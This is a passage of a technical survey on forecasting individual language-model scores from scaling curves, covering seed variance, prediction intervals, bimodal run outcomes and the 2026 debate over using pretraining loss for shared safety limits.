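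The range of settings tested also matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared weight decay of 0.033 and 0.1, while Han and colleagues found most of the benefit above 0.1. Liu and colleagues produced their spoiled model with an objective that no developer would choose. Conventional settings may therefore produce similar models at equal loss, even though less common ones do not.

The common curves also provide indirect evidence about seeds. A new model size or learning rate is a far larger change than the single bit that Summers and Dinneen altered, so each model on these curves is in effect a new random draw, even where the nominal seed stayed the same. If the seed had a large effect on these tests, the models' scores would scatter widely around the curve. But a scatter of one or two points would be hard to see on a plot that runs from very weak models to much stronger ones.

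Models that closely fit the same curve on broad tests can also differ greatly on a narrow one. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found separate clusters in the loss on exam questions but not in the training loss. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu raised the related objection that standard benchmark averages can hide differences in retrieval between models of the same size. These differences appear when a model has to find a fact in only 500 tokens of background text. Most of the tests that put Mamba and Llama on nearly the same curve are short multiple-choice questions, which require little retrieval.

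The comparisons miss some skills because none of the models learn them well. According to Allen-Zhu, even models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely learn to combine two remembered facts without writing down the intermediate step. Smaller models of any design will all score badly on this task, so their equal scores cannot show which design would learn it better. He therefore prefers to train models on artificial data rich enough to teach one skill well, and then test that skill on new examples.

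The effect of model size is still in dispute. Liu and colleagues found that larger models were better at the same loss, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues and Qin and colleagues found that size made almost no difference. The disagreement may come from the probes or from the unusually low losses on simplified text, but none of these studies separates the two. A direct test would compare a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly to the same loss, both before and after fine-tuning. It would also need several pretraining seeds at each size, because a gap between two single models could come from the seed instead of the size.

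## Predicting one model from a scaling fit

Before paying for a large training run, developers often train several small models and fit curves to the results to predict the large model's score. Even if the prediction is accurate for the average run, it can be badly wrong for the one model the developer gets.

### From size to loss to accuracy

The forecast usually has two steps. Developers first predict the task loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the text of the correct answers on a test. *Signal and Noise* uses the Chinchilla formula for this, but fits its five constants to task loss instead of pretraining loss. An S-shaped curve then converts the task loss L into accuracy:

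accuracy = c + h / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

When the loss is very high, accuracy is close to c, which is usually the score from guessing. As the loss falls, accuracy climbs toward c + h. The climb is half complete at L₀, and k sets how steep it is.

For example, on a test with four options per question and made-up constants of c = 25%, h = 70 points, L₀ = 1 and k = 6, a model with a task loss of 1.5 scores 28%, one with 1.0 scores 60%, and one with 0.8 scores 79%. If the predicted loss is off by 0.02, the predicted accuracy is off by about 2 points in the middle of the curve but only 0.4 points at a loss of 1.5. Small models are often on this flat lower part of the curve. It is then hard to tell from their scores where the climb begins or how high it goes, because very different curves can fit those scores equally well.

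The fitting method also affects the forecast. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman et al.) fits the first step with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight than ordinary least squares. This is sensible if an outlier is an accident that will not recur. But if the outlier is a failed run, and one run in five fails the same way, the curve mostly describes the successful runs and the forecast leaves out the risk of failure.

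### The average run and the next run

If the curve has the right shape, the uncertainty about a new model has two parts:

prediction variance = variance of the fitted average + run-to-run variance

The fitted average is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of small models. The new run will also differ from the true average, so its result would be uncertain even if the developer knew that average exactly. The developer therefore needs a prediction interval, which covers both sources of uncertainty, rather than a confidence interval for the average, which covers only the first.

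As an example, suppose that a developer trains models of five sizes, each twice as large as the last, and wants to predict a model eight times larger than the biggest of them. Scores rise by the same amount with each doubling, and the estimated standard deviation between runs is 1 point at every size. The usual formulas for a straight line give these 95% ranges:

| Runs per size | Range for the average score | Range for one new run |
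|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 5.2 points | ± 6.1 points |
| 10 | ± 1.0 points | ± 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | ± 0 points | ± 2.0 points |

More small runs help a lot at first, but no number of them can bring the range for one new run below 2 points.

The predicted average also becomes less certain farther from the data. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalization layers before the main operations (pre-norm) and after them (post-norm). Their fitted curves implied that post-norm would eventually outperform pre-norm at sizes beyond those they tested if each design had its own irreducible error, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same one. Because the same data led to both predictions, they relied on the range where they had trained models, in which pre-norm was better.

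The variance formula leaves out a third error, which arises if the curve has the wrong shape. For any one small model,

distance from the fitted curve = luck of that run + error of the curve at that size

With one run per size, a developer can't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of size. If the third of five models scores 4 points below the curve, for example, it may have had an unlucky seed, or progress may really slow down at that size. The two explanations imply different forecasts for the large model. Repeating that size a few times would help distinguish them. If the new runs also score about 4 points low, the curve is wrong there, but if they land on the curve, the original run was unlucky.

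Poor tuning can look like either of these. Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of settings, such as learning rates, at each model size and fitted curves to the resulting loss. With 4 settings they could not see a scaling law, with 64 they saw an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings, so part of the scatter among small models may disappear as models get larger.

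Developers who want to include run-to-run variance have few public measurements to use. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) knew of only one public set of models pretrained with several seeds and including multiple checkpoints. That set, PolyPythias, stops at 410 million parameters. The 20 models of *Signal and Noise* extend the range to one billion. For much larger models, developers have to rely on a handful of published repeats or assume that the spread at small sizes applies to them too.

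Haupt and colleagues also found that, among the 410-million-parameter models, results on questions from HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and ARC-Challenge varied more between seeds than results on questions from the other tests. Yet the average HellaSwag score hardly varied between the ten runs with seven billion parameters, so a developer may be able to predict that average very closely but not which questions the model will get right.

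### One cluster or two

The usual forecast works well when the runs' scores form a single tight cluster. On HellaSwag, the ten seven-billion-parameter runs averaged 70.08% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an eleventh run of the same recipe would very probably score between 69.8% and 70.4%. Any large error in a forecast for such a test must therefore come from the fitted curve.

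Now suppose that 80% of runs score 90 on some task and the other 20% score 5. Then

mean = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 = 73

standard deviation = (90 − 5) × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 34

No run scores near the mean of 73. The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, runs from about 6 to 140. It includes impossible scores above 100 and just misses the score of 5 that one run in five would get. A useful forecast would give an 80% chance of about 90 and a 20% chance of about 5.

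A developer might never notice the second cluster. If the same 80–20 split held at each of five small model sizes, a developer with one run per size would have a 33% chance of seeing no failures and a 41% chance of seeing exactly one, which would be easy to dismiss as an outlier or a bug.

Repeating the runs helps less than one might hope. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with n straight successes, at one-sided 95% confidence:

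| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten successes in ten runs would reassure most people, but they do not rule out that one run in four fails.

### How forecasts have performed

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues used the two-step method to predict how OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, would score on 30 tasks. They fitted the curves to much smaller models, starting at 190 million parameters. They measured each forecast's error as a share of the true score, so predicting 82% for a model that scores 80% counts as a 2.5% error.

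They also measured how much the 13B model's score on each task varied over its last 30 checkpoints, which were 1,000 training steps apart. Tasks with noisier scores tended to have larger forecast errors (R = 0.65), so the noise accounts for about 43% of the variation in error between tasks. With only 30 tasks, the 95% interval for R is roughly 0.38 to 0.82. Dividing both the noise and the error by the score probably strengthens the correlation somewhat.

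Heineman and colleagues suggest that forecast error can't reliably be smaller than the score's variation between checkpoints. If a score varies by 3% from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast that is only 1% off was partly lucky. On four tasks, including MMLU and the trivia test TriviaQA, the forecast errors were all around 2% to 3%, but the variation between checkpoints differed. Where that variation was small, the error must come mostly from the fitted curve, while on the other tasks it could be chance.

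This test used a single 13B run. The noise was temporary fluctuation in scores within that run, so the correlation gives no information about how a 13B model trained with another seed would have scored. A low forecast error also shows only that this run ended near the curve.

Forecast errors were smaller for two single tasks, TriviaQA and Jeopardy, than for averages over groups of tasks. Both tasks require short written answers. Developers often forecast an average in the hope that errors on different tasks will cancel, but the errors add up if the curve is wrong in the same direction for several tasks.

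*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), an earlier survey led by Nicholas Lourie, gives a more pessimistic picture of forecasting test scores. It found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, meaning that scores followed a predictable trend as models improved. On the other tasks, scores went up and down, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

The 39% is the share of tasks with a regular trend, not the chance that a forecast for one model will be right. A task whose average follows a regular trend can still have runs that fall into two clusters. Some of the tasks that looked irregular might have looked regular with more seeds, because chance alone can make a curve with one run per size drop or jump.

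The figure also depends on the set-up. The survey, which reused models from two existing projects, concludes that changing the pretraining text, the text used to measure loss, or the task can change the trend or remove it. It limits its claim to current practice and allows that better ways of measuring and fitting could make more tasks predictable.

### Ways to improve a forecast

Repeating small runs takes relatively little compute. If developers increase the data in proportion to model size, the compute for a run grows with the square of the size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million. A developer could therefore train dozens of models at each small size with different seeds, separate seed noise from errors in the fitted curve, and look for clusters in the results.

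But the spread among small models may not carry over to larger ones. In the question-forming experiments, three-layer models formed one cluster and six-layer models formed two, so a developer who had repeated only the three-layer runs would have expected one cluster at six layers too. Developers also cannot use small runs to estimate the spread in an ability that no small model has.

Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of each small model's last few checkpoints before fitting the curve. They scored the models in bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The forecast error fell on 20 of the 30 tasks. If averaging made no difference, 20 or more improvements would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence for a general benefit is moderate. The gain was large on some tests, such as GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the error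 fell from 7.5% to 3.9%. On HumanEval, the error rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. Averaging removes temporary changes in a run's scores, but not lasting differences between runs.

**Using continuous metrics.** A model that gets no mathematics problems right can still give the correct answers more and more probability as it grows, and bits per byte registers that progress. When Heineman and colleagues used models of up to one billion parameters to predict the 13B model, forecasts of bits per byte had a lower relative error than forecasts of the usual score on 73% of the tests. These are some of the results:

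| Test | Error for the usual score | Error for bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP, short programs | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| Jeopardy | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 7.6% | 27.8% |

The gains on programming and mathematics are impressive, but a 1% error in bits per byte does not mean a 1% error in the number of working programs. To predict that number, the developer still needs a curve from loss to score, which adds its own error. Predictions for Jeopardy and SQuAD got much worse, so continuous metrics are not a safe default for every test.

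They also do not merge separate clusters of runs, such as those Zhao and colleagues found in the loss on exam questions. As with accuracy, a smooth curve through the average loss does not describe any actual run if the losses form separate clusters.

**Dropping or down-weighting noisy questions.** Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by how well they separated good models from bad ones relative to their noise. The 16 best subjects together gave a clearer signal than the whole exam. Some of the noise comes from bad questions, because half of the 20 subjects known to have errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 noisiest. Haupt and colleagues reach a similar recommendation from economic theory. In the simplest version of their model, the ideal weight of a question is

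weight = value × x / (x + r × s)

where x measures how cheaply a developer can improve the result, s is its variance and r is the developer's dislike of risk. More variance means less weight.

Dropping high-variance questions makes sense for ranking models or rewarding progress, but it can backfire when the goal is to predict one model. A question has the highest possible variance when half the runs always get it right and the other half always get it wrong. Dropping such questions makes the forecast look better by removing the abilities on which runs differ most.

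**Forecasting the success probability.** Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast should predict both how likely a run is to acquire an ability and how well successful runs will do. This directly addresses the problem of two clusters, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a developer trains 20 runs at each of three model sizes, each double the last, and 30%, 50% and 70% of them succeed. A standard logistic fit then predicts a 97% success probability for a model eight times the size of the largest. The 95% interval runs from about 65% to 99.8%, so after 60 runs the developer still could not rule out a one-in-three chance of failure. With 200 runs per size, the interval would narrow to roughly 93% to 99%.

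The calculation also assumes that the chance of success keeps rising at the same rate, but in the counting experiments this chance fell at first as models got wider. The range in which some runs succeed and others fail can also be narrow. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the smaller Qwen model with 5% exam questions in its data, most runs scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split, and above 20% all 80 scored around chance or better. If a developer's small runs all fall on the failing side of such a range, the developer has no trend to extrapolate.

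Testing the finished model directly avoids the uncertainty from both the scaling curve and the seed. If the model solves 300 randomly chosen three-digit sums without a mistake, its error rate on such sums is below 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of how other runs performed. However, the result arrives only after the developer has paid for the training, and it applies only to that model and to questions like those in the test. Anyone who retrains the model with a new seed, or fine-tunes it, has to test it again.

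None of these methods covers an ability that nobody thinks to test, because there are no scores to fit. The only available measurement is the loss, which a rare ability hardly affects. Results on other tests are a weak substitute. Among the fine-tuned BERT models of D'Amour and colleagues, for example, doing well on one stress test did little to predict results on most of the others. Lourie and colleagues assume that equal loss means similar abilities, which would include untested ones, but their evidence comes from abilities that were tested.

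### The loss record of November 2026

Forecasting from loss became a matter of public debate in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the rival developer Anthropic, published his own company's loss curve in reply. As he describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

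The OpenAI record covers 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further), all measured on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

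According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and almost three years at the earlier rate, so the forecast depends heavily on which rate continues. The recent rate is based on less than a year of releases.

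Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the trend. The drop from GPT-4 to the mathematics model is 0.15, almost 20 times the scatter that Kim and colleagues found between small runs, though those runs used very different models and text. Measurement problems are a more serious possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out data set is small, that a change of tokenizer may have affected the numbers, and that the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

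Even if the trend is real, it is little help in predicting what one finished model can do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress in between almost entirely to post-training, the training that follows pretraining, and to the shift to models that reason before they answer. Writing out a chain of reasoning can help a model solve a problem, but it does not change the base model's loss.

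In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in open-weight models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model capability. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, the index rose 52% as fast over time as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress would therefore have happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, which may use different post-training.

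Loss can also break from its earlier trend while broad capability indexes stay on theirs, as has happened with OpenAI's models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR proposed this in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

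The record is even weaker for single abilities, because it has one model at each point and successive models differ in much more than their seed. One model with a loss of 0.76 made discoveries in mathematics, but a single success rules out only success probabilities below 5%. Nearly every run with that loss might have done the same, or OpenAI might have been fairly lucky. People also linked that loss to mathematics only afterward. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

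Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The studies of common curves mostly support this claim about general strength. But a limit on loss may not keep developers from building a model with one particular dangerous skill, because two runs could stop at the same permitted loss, one with the skill and one without it. Only testing each model for that skill would show which one has it.
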